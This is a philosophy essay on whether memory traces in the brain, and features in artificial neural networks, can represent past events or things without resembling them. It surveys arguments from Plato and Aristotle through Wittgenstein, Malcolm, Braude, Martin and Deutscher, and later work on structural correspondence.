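# Can an internal state represent something without resembling it? Memory traces and the features of neural networks

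## What a memory trace is supposed to do

A memory trace is a lasting change that an experience leaves in a person or animal and that later helps them remember it. Neuroscientists call it an engram and identify it with particular cells and connections in the brain. Accounts of memory have relied on something like this since antiquity, and most neuroscientists today probably accept that engrams exist, as De Brigard (2020) notes in *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces*. A minority of philosophers deny that any trace could play that role. Brain tissue looks nothing like the events people remember, so these philosophers ask what could make one bit of tissue the record of one event. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers. Researchers describe some of the numbers inside these programs as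 representing cities, days of the week or positions on a game board, though the numbers look nothing like those things.

In *The Elusiveness of Memory* (2017), one of the critics, the physician and philosopher Raymond Tallis, uses the example of remembering a friend's smile from last week. Suppose Ann saw Ben smile on a station platform last Tuesday and remembers it today. The smile ended within seconds, so whatever connects Ann with it now has to be something present in her. On the usual view, that is a state of her neurons. What makes this state about Ben's smile last Tuesday rather than another smile or nothing at all? The state came from the smile, and that might be enough. The state might instead have to resemble the smile in some way, or the answer might lie in what the rest of Ann's brain does with it.

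Ann's memory is episodic, meaning that it concerns a particular event she lived through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Memory* distinguishes this from memory for facts and skills. Ann can know that Ben has a chipped tooth without recalling any occasion on which she noticed it, and she can ride a bicycle without recalling a single lesson. The dispute over traces is mostly about episodic memory, because an episodic memory has to be about one specific event.

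### From wax to engram

The oldest model of a memory trace is the block of wax in Plato's *Theaetetus*. In the Perseus Digital Library's English text, Socrates asks his companion to assume "for the sake of argument" that each soul contains such a block. Perceptions and thoughts stamp the wax as a signet ring would, and people remember whatever is stamped there for as long as the image lasts. Socrates uses the wax to explain mistakes. Someone who knows both Theaetetus and Theodorus sees the two men far off and matches each sight to the wrong imprint. So the model already included both a stored mark and a later act of matching something to it by likeness.

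Aristotle's *On Memory and Reminiscence* (in J. I. Beare's translation of 1930) keeps the comparison to a seal and asks why a person who has only the impression before her remembers the absent thing, instead of just inspecting the impression. Aristotle answers that an impression is like a portrait. One can look at a portrait of a man named Koriskos simply as a painted figure or as a likeness of Koriskos, and one can likewise take an inner impression by itself or as a likeness of something past. He admits that people get this wrong, as Antipheron of Oreus did when he took mere imaginings for things that had happened to him. This example is a problem for Aristotle's answer, because Antipheron also regarded an inner image as a likeness. Something other than how a person regards an image must determine whether it is a record.

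Later writers turned from pictures towards mechanisms. Engelhardt and Levy (2023), in *The memory engram*, credit Cicero with the first use of the word "trace" (*vestigium*) for what memory keeps. They also describe René Descartes's account in *L'Homme* (1664), in which a fluid he called the animal spirit flows through tiny tubes in the brain. Tubes that an experience has opened stay open, or at least reopen more easily afterwards. Descartes still thought that the flow outlines a figure on the brain's inner surface. But a tube's tendency to reopen is a disposition rather than a figure, because it is a change in what the brain will do next time.

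The German zoologist Richard Semon coined "engram" in 1904. Schacter, Eich and Tulving (1978), in *Richard Semon's Theory of Memory*, quote his definition: "the enduring though primarily latent modification in the irritable substance produced by a stimulus". (The irritable substance is living tissue that responds to stimulation.) He called the influences that activate a latent engram "ecphory". He thought that the return of part of the original situation can bring back the whole, so the station clock might be enough to remind Ann of Ben's smile. He declined to guess what physical form an engram takes. He also held, mistakenly, that memory and heredity share one mechanism. Schacter and colleagues count this mistake among the reasons psychologists forgot him, and present-day talk of engrams leaves it out. His definition requires an engram to have a cause and to last, but not to resemble anything.

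An engram is also not the same as a memory. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that whatever an event leaves behind, "it isn't the memory", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of traces agree. The cue, the surroundings and the rememberer's present concerns all contribute to remembering, so a trace needs to be only one contributor, though an indispensable one.

### Representing and looking alike

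Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a shopping list, the vehicle is the ink marks and the content is that the household needs milk. The marks can represent this even though they are blue and milk is white. In Ann's case, the vehicle is some state of her neurons and the content is Ben's smile on the platform.

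A state with inaccurate content misrepresents what it is about. De Brigard imagines several people who watch a boat capsize. One of them, Bea, later recalls that it rolled to port, when it actually rolled to starboard. Her memory is still about that boat on that day. Every theory in the dispute has to account for this kind of error. If a trace were about whatever it matched best, Bea's would be about some other boat that did roll to port, and she would have made no mistake.

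A vehicle can be like what it represents in two ways. Plain resemblance is the sharing of properties such as shape or colour, as when a paint card has the same green as the wall. Structural correspondence is a mapping under which relations among vehicles mirror relations among the things represented. In a bar chart of monthly rainfall, for example, each bar is mapped to a month, and one bar is taller than another exactly when its month was wetter. The bars preserve the order of the months by rainfall without being wet themselves. A single bar on an unmarked page mirrors nothing, so the correspondence belongs to the set of bars. Similarly, for a memory trace of one smile to have a structural correspondence, it would need either parts whose relations mirror those within the smile or a place among many other traces.

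Three familiar objects show that representing and looking alike can come apart:

- A portrait of one identical twin looks just as much like the other twin, and yet it is a portrait only of the first. Plain resemblance is therefore not enough for representation.
- The word "smile" looks like no smile at all, so plain resemblance is not necessary either.
- A road map is flat and carries no traffic, but the distances between its dots are proportional to the distances between the towns.

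The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes first-order resemblance, in which a trace shares physical properties with what it represents, from second-order resemblance, in which their structures correspond. It considers first-order resemblance unlikely in the brain, since no trace shares the relevant physical properties with a remembered elephant or conversation. Second-order resemblance remains plausible. Aristotle held an early version of this idea, supposing that a person thinks of large and distant things by means of inner figures and movements that are smaller than the outer ones but proportional to them.

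Painters, speakers and map-makers settle what the three objects stand for, and other people learn to read them. A trace seems to have no such maker or reader, since nobody reads Ann's neurons. Tallis and others use this difference to argue that one must already remember an episode to recognise a trace as its record, an objection known as the recognition regress. Some defenders of traces answer that a vehicle needs not a reader but a consumer, which is a later process that takes the vehicle as input and acts on it. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that starts the boiler. The switch consumes the state of the strip without recognising it as a sign of anything.

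### Malcolm's three conditions

So far, a trace has meant a lasting change with a certain cause and a certain later effect. Critics usually attack a more demanding notion. Norman Malcolm, a student of Wittgenstein and a leading opponent of traces, described this notion, and De Brigard reconstructs his description as three conditions. Here *E* is Ann's seeing the smile at time *t*₁, *R* is her recollecting it at time *t*₃, and *M* is the trace, which exists during the interval *t*₂ between them.

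1. The causal condition: *E* causes *M*, and *M* in turn causes *R*.
2. The retention condition: *M* takes on the content of the experience at *t*₁ and keeps it unchanged until retrieval at *t*₃.
3. The isomorphism condition: *M* has the same structure as what Ann remembers, and by preserving that structure it gives her recollection the structure of her experience.

The causal condition is the one most defenders of traces care about. It is central to the causal theory of memory, which holds that remembering an episode requires a causal link to one's experience of it, carried by a trace. Alone, the condition is rather weak. In a letter of 1630, Descartes described a man who weeps when he hears a galliard, a lively dance, because something bad has happened to him every time he has heard one. The music may remind him of those occasions, or he may weep without knowing why. In both cases his experiences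 left a lasting change that now has effects, but only in the first does he remember any of the episodes. A theory of episodic memory therefore needs more than a causal chain.

Retention is meant to supply it, but "unchanged" is a demanding condition. One detail changed in Bea's memory of the boat, and people who remember an event well still lose parts of it and fill in others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal theory can allow for this because it does not require the trace to provide the full content of the later memory. A defender of the theory can therefore require some content to be retained without requiring perfect storage.

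Isomorphism is the most contested of the three conditions. De Brigard reports an argument by John Heil that experiences have no structure, which would leave no structure for a trace to preserve. Even if experiences do have structure, isomorphism does not follow from the second condition. A diary entry reading "Ben smiled at the station" keeps some of what Ann saw, though its letters are not arranged like the features of Ben's face. An argument against shared structure therefore defeats traces as Malcolm described them, but it defeats traces in general only if content cannot last without shared structure. De Brigard defends only the causal condition, and he thinks the constant change in neural mechanisms should make philosophers reconsider the other two.

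### Two questions about a trace

Much of the literature is about how traces represent past events. Robins (2016), in *Representing the past*, divides this into two questions. The Content Determination Question is how traces, as mental representations, come to have content at all. The Memory Trace Question is what makes traces different from other mental representations.

Besides remembering Ben's smile, Ann believes that he smiles easily, hopes that he will smile at dinner on Friday, and can imagine him smiling at a funeral. The first question, what ties a state to Ben, applies equally to all of these. The second is what sets the memory apart from the others, and content alone may not settle it. Robins describes a woman who finds her old journals in the attic and reads about events that she has not thought of in decades. She remembers the events if the journals jog her memory, but not if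 she had forgotten them entirely and is learning about them afresh, even though her new thoughts may be just as accurate. For a causal theorist, the difference depends partly on when she acquired the state that now produces those thoughts.

Robins argues that supporters of the causal theory have failed to separate the two questions, and that a theory of memory can leave the first one open because everyone who explains the mind by representations has to answer it. Her distinction also shows that the complaint about unlikeness is not limited to memory. If brain states cannot be about a smile because they do not look like one, the same objection applies to Ann's beliefs and hopes about Ben. Tallis accepts a similar consequence, since he holds that a purely physical account of the world cannot include even the aboutness of present perception. But anyone who explains perception and belief by brain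 states needs a further reason to object to explaining memory that way.

### Weights and activations

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of their connections, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function *g* to get the number it passes on: *a*ⱼ = *g*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ). Training sets the strengths *w*, called weights, and they persist between uses. The network computes the numbers *a*, called activations, while it processes an input. A list of *n* activations defines a point in *n*-dimensional space, and a feature is a direction or shape in that space that varies with some property of the input or the world. For instance, as a network processes the names of cities, its activations might shift steadily along one direction from southern cities to northern ones. To test this, a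 researcher can train a probe, a small model that estimates a property from the activations. The simplest kind computes *u*·*a* + *b*, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and adjusts *u* and *b* until the result is close to the latitude. If the probe works on cities outside its training set, the activations carry information about latitude, but the probe is not part of the network, so its success doesn't show that the network uses that information. Testing that takes an intervention, which means changing a vehicle directly to see what changes downstream. For example, the researcher could push the activations along *u* and check whether the network now places the city further north.

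McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, modelled human memory as a network of simple units. In their model, processing an event forms patterns of activation, and the event's trace is the change this processing makes to the strengths of the connections, or weights. Semon's pair of terms fits this model well. Weights persist as traces do and can lie idle for any length of time. A network that nobody is running keeps its weights, just as Ann keeps her trace of the smile through a night of dreamless sleep. Activations are temporary, like acts of recollection.

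The match is inexact in two ways. Activations arise whenever a network processes anything, so they correspond to perceiving and reasoning as much as to recollecting. And many training examples adjust the same weights, so it is hard to identify any group of weights as the trace of one example. McClelland and Rumelhart's model had this property too, since it superimposed the traces of separate events. Robins's two questions can also be separated here. A pattern of activations might be about Paris, which would raise the first question, even if nothing in the network amounts to a memory of any particular text about Paris it learned from.

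## The view that no stored state can represent a past episode

Some philosophers accept that Ann needs a working brain to remember Ben's smile on the platform, but deny that any state stored in it could represent that one past event. Ludwig Wittgenstein sketched the objection in 1946–47, in the notes now known as *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology*. Fuller versions followed in Norman Malcolm's *Memory and Mind* (1977), John Heil's *Traces of Things Past* (1978) and Howard Bursen's *Dismantling the Memory Machine* (1978). Rosen, who defended traces, had already conceded in *An Argument for the Logical Notion of a Memory Trace* (1975) that there had been "a very effective campaign" against them for a decade. The campaigners were few, though, and Braude, himself a critic of traces, refers in *Commentary on False Memory Syndrome* to a "small body" of philosophical works.

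Tallis took his version from Stephen Braude's "Memory Without a Trace", which appeared in the *European Journal of Parapsychology* (*EJP Special Issue on Memory and Psi*, 2006). Braude worked on alleged psychic phenomena, and Cardeña (2026), in *In Memoriam*, ranks him as that field's most consequential philosopher of recent decades. He used the argument against theories that interested his readers, such as the suggestion that a transplanted organ carries some of its donor's memories. But none of his premises concerns psychic phenomena, and he set aside the supposed evidence for survival after death while he argued for them, so a reader who thinks parapsychology worthless can still assess the argument. Braude also thought that the material of a trace makes no difference, and that the same problem arises for wax, holograms and nerve cells. If he is right, it also arises for the weights of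 a neural network.

### The four premises

Put together from these writers, the critics' case runs as follows:

1. Neural activity does not look like the episode.
2. Shared structure does not help, since any two things are alike in some respect and nothing in the trace selects the respect that matters.
3. A structure that fits one smile fits many, so it cannot single out this smile.
4. Someone must therefore take the trace as a record of the episode, which requires remembering the episode already.

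If all four premises are true, a trace cannot explain how Ann remembers the smile, because she would have to remember it in order to use the trace. Tallis goes through every step and credits Braude with much of the reasoning. Older critics supply parts of the argument. *Wittgenstein and the Memory Debate* (Moyal-Sharrock, 2009) documents that Wittgenstein thought people might one day conclude that the nervous system contains no copy of a particular memory. He also asked what could make a brain structure represent one tune rather than another. Bursen used tunes too, including ones that someone recognises or hums in altered form. Heil devised the example that best explains the fourth premise. Malcolm concluded that traces offer only "an illusion of explanation".

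### Why likeness is not enough

Nobody in the dispute thinks that a firing pattern looks like a smile, and Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968) gives a reason to think that resemblance would be the wrong relation even if it did. Resemblance is reflexive (everything resembles itself) and symmetric (if *x* resembles *y*, then *y* resembles *x*), but representation is neither. A photograph of Ben resembles itself without being a photograph of itself, and Ben resembles the photograph without being a picture of it. If representing were simply resembling, and Ann's trace resembled Ben's smile, then the smile would also represent the trace. Like the portrait of the twin, this shows only that resemblance is not enough for representation, and it could still be part of it. A one-way relation such as causation might be the other part, since Ben's face helped to produce the photograph and not the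 other way round.

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had proposed that a trace shares the structure of the experience. Braude replied that nothing is structurally like anything else until someone sets a standard of comparison. He asked his audience to compare one triangle with three other triangles and a rectangle. If the angles and the orientation both have to match, none of the four is like the first triangle. If only the angles have to match, one is. If any three-sided figure counts, all three other triangles are. A mathematician can also write a rule that maps the first triangle onto the rectangle.

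Goodman made the same point by counting shared properties in his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity". Suppose that every set of things corresponds to a property, that of belonging to the set. Then any two of *n* things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. If the three things are Ann's trace, Ben's smile and the station clock, the trace and the smile share two properties, because both belong to the set of those two and to the set of all three. The trace and the clock also share two. By this count, the trace is no more like the smile than it is like the clock, and it is more like the smile only if some properties matter more than others.

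Contrary to Braude's view, some properties can matter more than others independently of people's needs and interests. A lock, for example, responds to the shape of a key but not to its colour. The rest of Ann's brain could similarly respond to some properties of a trace and not to others. The premise that nothing *in the trace* selects the relevant respect may well be true, but something else in Ann could still select it.

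The claim that one structure fits many smiles is harder to reject. Ben also smiled on Monday, in much the same way. A structure that matched Tuesday's smile in every detail would match Monday's almost as well, and if the two smiles were exactly alike it would match both perfectly, so adding detail would not help. Tallis says that a neural form would lack the singularity of that face at that moment. Wittgenstein had made the point in a lecture. He imagined that hearing *God Save the King* changes a certain area of the brain, and that destroying the area stops a person remembering the occasion. He saw no reason to think that the new structure represents *God Save the King* better than *Rule Britannia*. His example grants that the structure is necessary for remembering, but this does not settle what the structure represents.

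Braude draws on Bursen's discussion of tunes to raise the opposite difficulty. He can recognise Beethoven's Fifth Symphony at a quarter of its usual speed, with wrong notes, on kazoos, or when somebody taps the opening rhythm on a table. A trace that recorded the tempo, pitch and instruments of one performance would not match these versions, but a trace without those details would seem to have nothing to distinguish the Fifth from "Yankee Doodle". Braude concludes that trace theorists must believe in an abstract essence common to every possible performance, which he considers bad philosophy.

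But recognition does not need an essence. The kazoo version keeps the melody and the tapping keeps the rhythm, and either may overlap enough with what the listener has retained to be recognized. Bernecker (2001), in *Russell on Mnemic Causation*, points out that people can read a sentence after someone has replaced every third letter with an *x*, and that networks of simple units are good at completing damaged patterns like this. No single letter is essential for reading the sentence. Knowing a symphony is also not an episodic memory, because it concerns no particular performance. The symphony example therefore counts against the view that traces are exact recordings, but it adds little to the problem of Monday's and Tuesday's smiles.

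### The recognition regress

In Heil's example, as Braude retells it, a host wants to remember everyone who came to his party. He asks each guest to leave something behind, and each leaves a tennis ball. The balls don't help, because any guest could have left any of them. The host then has the guests sign their balls, but some signatures are illegible and one guest has signed another's name as a joke. Photographs have the same drawback, since one shows a guest twenty-five years younger and another shows someone in a Halloween costume. Each object identifies the right guest only if the host can connect the two. If he needs another memento to do that, the same problem arises for that memento, and if he can simply remember who signed what, he didn't need the ball in the first place.

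The critics argue that Ann is in the same position as the host. To use a trace *M*₁, she must recognise it as the record of Ben's smile last Tuesday, and for that she must remember the smile. If a second trace *M*₂ carries this memory, she must recognise *M*₂ too, which requires a third trace *M*₃, and so on. Either the series never ends or at some point Ann remembers the smile without a trace. If she can do that, the critics see no reason to have introduced *M*₁. Tallis quotes Braude's summary, that we would "need to remember to remember".

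Wittgenstein wrote that even if remembering showed people scenes with the clarity of a hallucination, "it takes remembering to tell us that this is past". Gianfranco Dalla Barba, whose work Moyal-Sharrock describes, turned this into what he calls the memory trace paradox. He argues that a trace exists in the present, like everything else in the brain, and nothing about it marks it as belonging to the past. He also rejects the suggestion that an unconscious process inspects traces, discards the false ones and passes on the rest as genuine memories. He objects that such a process would have to do what a conscious rememberer does, so the theorist would have put a homunculus, a little person, inside the rememberer's head and would then have to explain how the homunculus remembers.

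Braude finds a further regress in recall. The smell of cologne, a stain on the carpet or the question "Who was at the party?" might each remind him of his friend Jones, though none of them resembles Jones. If he has to remember that the cologne was Jones's before it can remind him of Jones, his recall already depends on another memory. This is the weakest part of his case, because a cue may work, as Semon supposed, just by having been part of the original situation. It would then not need to resemble what it revives, and Braude would not need to think of the connection first.

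The main regress is a good argument if somebody has to recognise the trace, as the host has to look at his tennis balls and work out whose they are. But Ann's trace might need only a consumer, which recognises nothing. The critics reach their fourth premise by elimination, arguing that if likeness does not settle what a trace is about, an interpreter has to. Braude supports this with a picture of a dog. A teacher can hold it up and say "D is for dog", "C is for collie", "L is for Lassie" or "Z is for Ziggie", the name of a child's own pet, and the picture represents something different each time although nothing in it has changed. The example shows that use can determine content, but not that every use involves a person who understands what the thing stands for.

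The elimination also leaves out the trace's history. Wittgenstein imagined plants whose seeds contain nothing that corresponds to the plants they will grow into. Someone could tell what would grow from such a seed only by knowing which plant it came from, not by examining its structure. He suggested that thoughts might likewise arise out of something without matching structure. Yet in his example the seed's origin determines what kind of seed it is, without a likeness or an interpreter. Tallis would not accept origin as an answer for memory. He observes that causation runs from the smile to the experience, whereas the experience is about the smile, so aboutness runs the other way. That is a reason not to *identify* aboutness with causation. But a present state can still be related to one past event solely through its causes, as a scar is the scar of one particular accident whether or not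 anyone remembers which. Whether that relation amounts to representing the event is a further question.

### Remembering without an intermediary

If Ann has no trace of the smile, Tuesday must make a difference to her in some other way. Bertrand Russell described one in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He thought the physiological evidence for traces was "not quite conclusive" and wanted an account that mentioned only what people could observe. He called it mnemic causation, from the Greek word for memory. Write *E* for Ann's experience, *M* for a trace, *c* for a present cue such as the station clock, and *R* for her recollection. The two accounts are then:

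- Trace theory: *E* causes *M*, and later *M* and *c* together cause *R*.
- Mnemic causation: *E* and *c* together cause *R* directly, however long ago *E* happened.

C. D. Broad explained in 1925 that under Russell's theory, Ann's body must exist throughout the interval and its condition is relevant, but nothing in her body during that time corresponds to the experience or represents it.

Broad asked how an experience that no longer exists could do anything now. Bernecker defends Russell on this point. Russell took a cause to be an event of a kind that events of another kind regularly follow, so a cause doesn't have to do anything, and the regularity can hold across a gap in time. If time is infinitely divisible, there is some interval between any cause and a later effect, and trace theorists have to accept this for each link of their causal chain. Direct causation over a week is then strange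 but not incoherent. Wittgenstein was also willing to consider it. He thought that if a psychological regularity with no physiological counterpart upset people's concept of causality, that concept was overdue for a challenge.

In 1963 Malcolm held that talk of remembering implies nothing about causes. Three years later C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued for the causal theory. By 1977 Malcolm agreed that memory involves causation in some sense, but he denied that this requires a process connecting the past event to the remembering. In his example, someone asks how you know that a boat capsized, and you answer fully by saying that you saw it happen. It would be bizarre for the other person to ask whether you are certain that a process has been going on in you ever since. Malcolm took this to show that "because" has an ordinary use that implies nothing about what happens in between. The Internet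 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)* describes this later work on memory as more "destructive" than the earlier, which fits, since he was mostly removing a reason to believe in traces.

The critics' own view is that memory is an ability. People who recite a poem usually just begin, without picturing the printed page and reading from it, and on Wittgenstein's account the reciting can itself be the remembering. Malcolm added that a smile and a greeting may show recognition in one context and mere friendliness in another, so an act can count as remembering because of its surroundings rather than a hidden state behind it. Max Bennett and Peter Hacker, whom Moyal-Sharrock quotes, distinguish retaining an ability from storing one. A woman who learned to swim as a child can still swim at fifty, but it would be odd to ask where she stores that ability.

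Braude compares the brain to a musical instrument. A pianist needs a working piano to improvise, but the improvisation isn't stored in the piano. The comparison fails because an experience has to change a person for her to remember it later. An improvisation is new, so nobody expects to find it in the piano beforehand, and afterwards the piano can play anything else just as well. Ann's experience, however, must have changed her, because she could not have remembered that smile before Tuesday.

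### What direct causation leaves unexplained

De Brigard objects that Malcolm considers only successful remembering. Suppose you and your friend Mary, who have equally good eyesight, stand side by side and watch the boat capsize. A week later you remember it and she does not. Seeing it may explain why you remember, but Mary saw it too. De Brigard compares two people who swallow cyanide, one of whom dies while the other only turns pink and becomes short of breath. The cyanide is enough to explain the death on its own. To explain why one died and the other survived, a doctor has to mention something that happened between the swallowing and the outcome, such as a substance in the survivor's blood binding the poison.

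In the notation above, if *R* depended only on *E* and *c*, the same experience and the same cue would always produce the same recollection, and they plainly don't. Some of De Brigard's suggestions about Mary are less useful than others. If she wasn't paying attention, for example, her experience was itself different. His best case is a drug that she took just after the boat went over. The drug changes what she can recall without changing her experience, so it must have acted on something between the experience and the recollection. De Brigard relies here on James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, on which people can use a good explanation to work out what would have happened if things had been different, and so where they could intervene.

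A supporter of Malcolm might reply that he was analysing only successful remembering, not failures like Mary's, but De Brigard answers that the two are hard to separate. Bea thinks the boat rolled to port. Of her two companions, Al remembers the capsizing but not the direction of the roll, and Cory gets the direction right but thinks the red tip of the bow was purple. If any gap or error counts as failure, hardly anyone ever remembers anything, but if some are allowed, a theory of remembering has to explain how they arise.

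Memory errors also follow patterns. Bernecker mentions a person who goes upstairs to change a T-shirt for a pullover and ends up undressing completely. If traces share the same connections, a well-practised sequence of actions can take over from a similar but less familiar one. The view that past experiences act directly, without traces, gives no reason to expect this mistake rather than another.

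Russell's followers can reply that their theory makes a healthy brain a condition of all remembering, and that the drug perhaps damaged Mary's. Such damage would explain a general loss of memory, but not why Mary forgets the boat and remembers the lunch she had an hour earlier. To explain that, the difference in her brain would have to be in a state that seeing the boat produced and that recollecting the boat depends on. Such a state meets the causal condition for a trace. De Brigard argues that explanations of selective forgetting need such a state, whatever it turns out to be, though in 2020 he thought that neuroscientists were still far from isolating the mechanism behind the trace of a single event.

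Bernecker reaches a similar verdict on Russell after finding that Russell's theory and the trace theory agree about several puzzle cases. In one, Oscar has a car accident and tells Bert about it. A second accident then wipes out Oscar's memory of the first, Bert repeats the story to him, and Oscar tells it again. The first accident is a cause of what Oscar now says, but he doesn't remember it. A trace theorist can explain this by saying that the original trace is gone, and Russell can explain it by saying that the causal route ran through Bert and so was not direct.

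The theories differ on what happens between an experience and its recall. Without traces, Bernecker argues, Russell can say only that a person who has seen something stays disposed to recall it. But dispositions do not persist by themselves. A glass stays fragile for years because its material keeps a certain structure. If Russell's followers explain what keeps Ann disposed to recall the smile, they reintroduce the trace.

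Bernecker also argues, less convincingly, that forming a memory and retrieving it involve different kinds of dependence, which a theory with a single causal link cannot provide. He infers this from two cases. In the first, Oscar is so depressed that he later recalls every meeting as unpleasant, including one that really was. Bernecker says that Oscar does not remember that meeting's unpleasantness, because he would have recalled it as unpleasant however it had gone. In the second, a drug has made Bert so suggestible that he would report any event if prompted, even one that had never happened. Nobody prompts him, and he recalls a real event unaided. Bernecker says that Bert does remember the event, although he might have given the same report without experiencing it. But Russell could keep the single link and hold the actual cues fixed. With no prompt, Bert would not have reported an event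 he had never experienced, so his recollection does depend on his experience, while Oscar's still does not.

The arguments from selective forgetting and from dispositions together make a strong case that something specific to the episode lasts in the brain. Some critics can accept that. Bennett and Hacker allow that people retain the neural structures on which their abilities depend. Moyal-Sharrock grants that remembering depends on changes at synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, though she also writes that no physiological connections link her trip to Cambodia with her later recollections of it. Her two claims are consistent only if a "connection" has to be a representation and not just a cause. Neither Mary's drug nor Ann's lasting disposition shows that what lasts is a representation, because both arguments would equally support a state that helped Ann to remember the smile without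 being about it.

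## The view that a trace represents by sharing structure with the episode

If seeing Ben's smile left a specific trace in Ann's brain, the trace might represent the smile because of its structure. Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, developed an early version of this idea. In *Gestalt Psychology* (1929, revised in 1947), he considered a person who sees three white dots in a row. The middle dot appears between the other two, and Köhler proposed that the brain process behind seeing it also lies between the processes behind the others. He meant that it stands between them in how the three processes affect one another, not that they form a row inside the head. He called this agreement in order isomorphism, and he thought that a trace keeps something of the order of the process that left it. On this view, Ann's trace has parts whose relations match relations in her experience, such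 as the corners of Ben's mouth rising before his eyes narrowed.

### The painter and the record groove

Whereas Köhler compared the brain with experience, C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher compared the trace with the remembered thing itself in "Remembering" (1966), the paper that set out the causal theory of memory. In their best-known example, a painter agrees to paint an imaginary scene. He paints a detailed farmyard and believes he has invented it, but his parents recognise a farm he saw once as a child. Martin and Deutscher say he is remembering the farm without realising it. If he had never seen it and the match were a coincidence, he would not be remembering anything, however accurate the picture.

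*Extended and Constructive Remembering* (Sutton and Windhorst, 2009) quotes the analysis behind this verdict. To remember a public event, a person must have observed it and must now represent it "within certain limits of accuracy". Her experience must also have been "operative" in producing a state, or a series of states, that is finally operative in producing her present representation. A condition is operative if it helps bring something about, even if the same thing would have happened without it.

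Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, report Dorothea Debus's view that a genuine memory is something a person is disposed to take into account when she judges what happened. On this view, a theory that counts the painter as remembering is too broad, because he has no such disposition. But even if Debus is right about the word "remember", the farm still shaped the picture in detail, without the painter recognising anything in himself as a record of it.

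Martin and Deutscher added the requirement about structure to exclude a different kind of case. In Robins's version, someone hypnotises a woman at a birthday party, and afterwards she has spells in which she accepts whatever anyone tells her. During one spell, a friend describes the party, and she agrees with every detail. Her experience of the party produced a lasting state, which now produces an accurate account of it, but she is only agreeing with her friend. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the lasting state to be "a structural analogue of the thing remembered", as far as the person can represent that thing accurately. Her suggestible state fails this requirement. It would have led her to accept a description of any party, so nothing in it corresponds to this party's guests or cake.

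The paper mentions two familiar comparisons, the imprint of a coin in wax and the groove of a gramophone record, though Sutton and Windhorst point out that it does not explicitly endorse them. The groove is the better illustration. Positions further along it correspond to later moments in the music, and its side-to-side swings correspond to the sound's vibrations. Yet the groove is silent, and nobody could tell by looking at it what kind of music it holds.

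Martin and Deutscher required a trace to share less structure with an event than Malcolm did in his isomorphism condition. They saw no sense in the idea of a perfect analogue, and required only that a trace have at least as many features as there are details the person can relate. If Ann can report that Ben smiled with his mouth closed and that he was under the clock, her trace needs features for those details but not for the colour of his scarf. Sutton and Windhorst use this to answer Bernecker, who objected that structural analogues presuppose one natural way of dividing both the mind and the world into elements. The answer works, but it leaves a requirement that hardly concerns structure, because it only counts features, and three unrelated marks on a page have as many features as three details of a party.

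The requirement also leaves open what a trace is made of and where it is. Martin and Deutscher imagined creatures who get a factory-made metal box at birth and can remember only while connected to it. When connected, they remember as people do, without consulting the box. On Sutton and Windhorst's reading, the boxes carry structural analogues just as brains do. By contrast, suppose a student burns chemical formulas into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during an examination. The record is in his body, but he remembers only what he inscribed, not what he read in the book.

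Many later supporters of the causal theory have dropped the structural requirement. Robins notes that Martin and Deutscher gave no reason for preferring structural analogues to other representations. If the theory required only a "mental representation", it would still exclude the woman who merely agrees with her friend. Langland-Hassan reports in *Propping up the Causal Theory* that most philosophers now find the original wording too restrictive, because it settles the format of a trace in advance, when that is for scientists to discover. Michaelian and Robins wrote in 2018 that the view of representation behind the requirement was no longer widely endorsed. But in the same year Gualtiero Piccinini, whom Artiga quotes in *Understanding Structural Representations*, saw "an emerging consensus" that representation in cognitive science is best understood as structural.

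These two reports contradict each other less than they seem to. The older idea was that a single trace mirrors a single event. Recent work is mostly about whether the relations among a set of states mirror the relations among the things those states stand for.

### Relations among states

Artiga takes his definition of this mirroring from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Let *R* be a relation among vehicles and *S* a relation among things in the world. There is a structural correspondence between them if some function *f* maps the vehicles onto the things so that, for any two vehicles *a* and *b*:

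*R*(*a*, *b*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)).

"Onto" means that each thing has at least one vehicle, whereas "isomorphism" usually implies that it has exactly one. In the chart of monthly rainfall, *f* takes each bar to its month, *R* is "taller than" and *S* is "wetter than". Some philosophers require only one direction of the "if and only if". In practice the match is seldom perfect. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, require the match to be only as close as the task demands. A walker's map, for example, can leave out most of the bends in a stream.

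The formula doesn't mention shape or colour, so *R* could be a relation among firing rates and *S* a relation among distances. Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman explained this point in a 1970 paper on what they called second-order isomorphism. They asked people to judge how similar 15 American states are in shape, comparing all 105 pairs once from the names alone and once from the outlines. The two sets of judgements agreed closely, so whatever people had in mind when they read the names preserved many of the relations among the shapes. Shepard and Chipman concluded that the inner state for a square need not be square. It need only have a closer functional relation to the inner state for a rectangle than to the one for a green flash or the taste of a persimmon.

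Their experiment measured judgements rather than brain states, so it didn't show which relation among brain states produced the agreement. On this view, Ann's trace of the smile is more closely related to her traces of Ben's other smiles than to her trace of the station clock. But these relations are better suited to making a state about a certain *kind* of smile than about last Tuesday's smile in particular.

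### Which relations count

A theorem by the mathematician Max Newman seems to make structural correspondence trivial. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people can know the structure of the physical world but not its other qualities. Newman replied in 1928 that any collection with the right number of things can have any structure. Russell admitted in a letter that he had overlooked this.

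Any set of vehicles with a relation *R* among them structurally corresponds to any other collection with the same number of members. Let *f* be any one-to-one pairing of the vehicles with those members, and let *S* be the relation that holds between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) exactly when *R* holds between *a* and *b*. The definition of structural correspondence is then satisfied, because *S* was defined to satisfy it.

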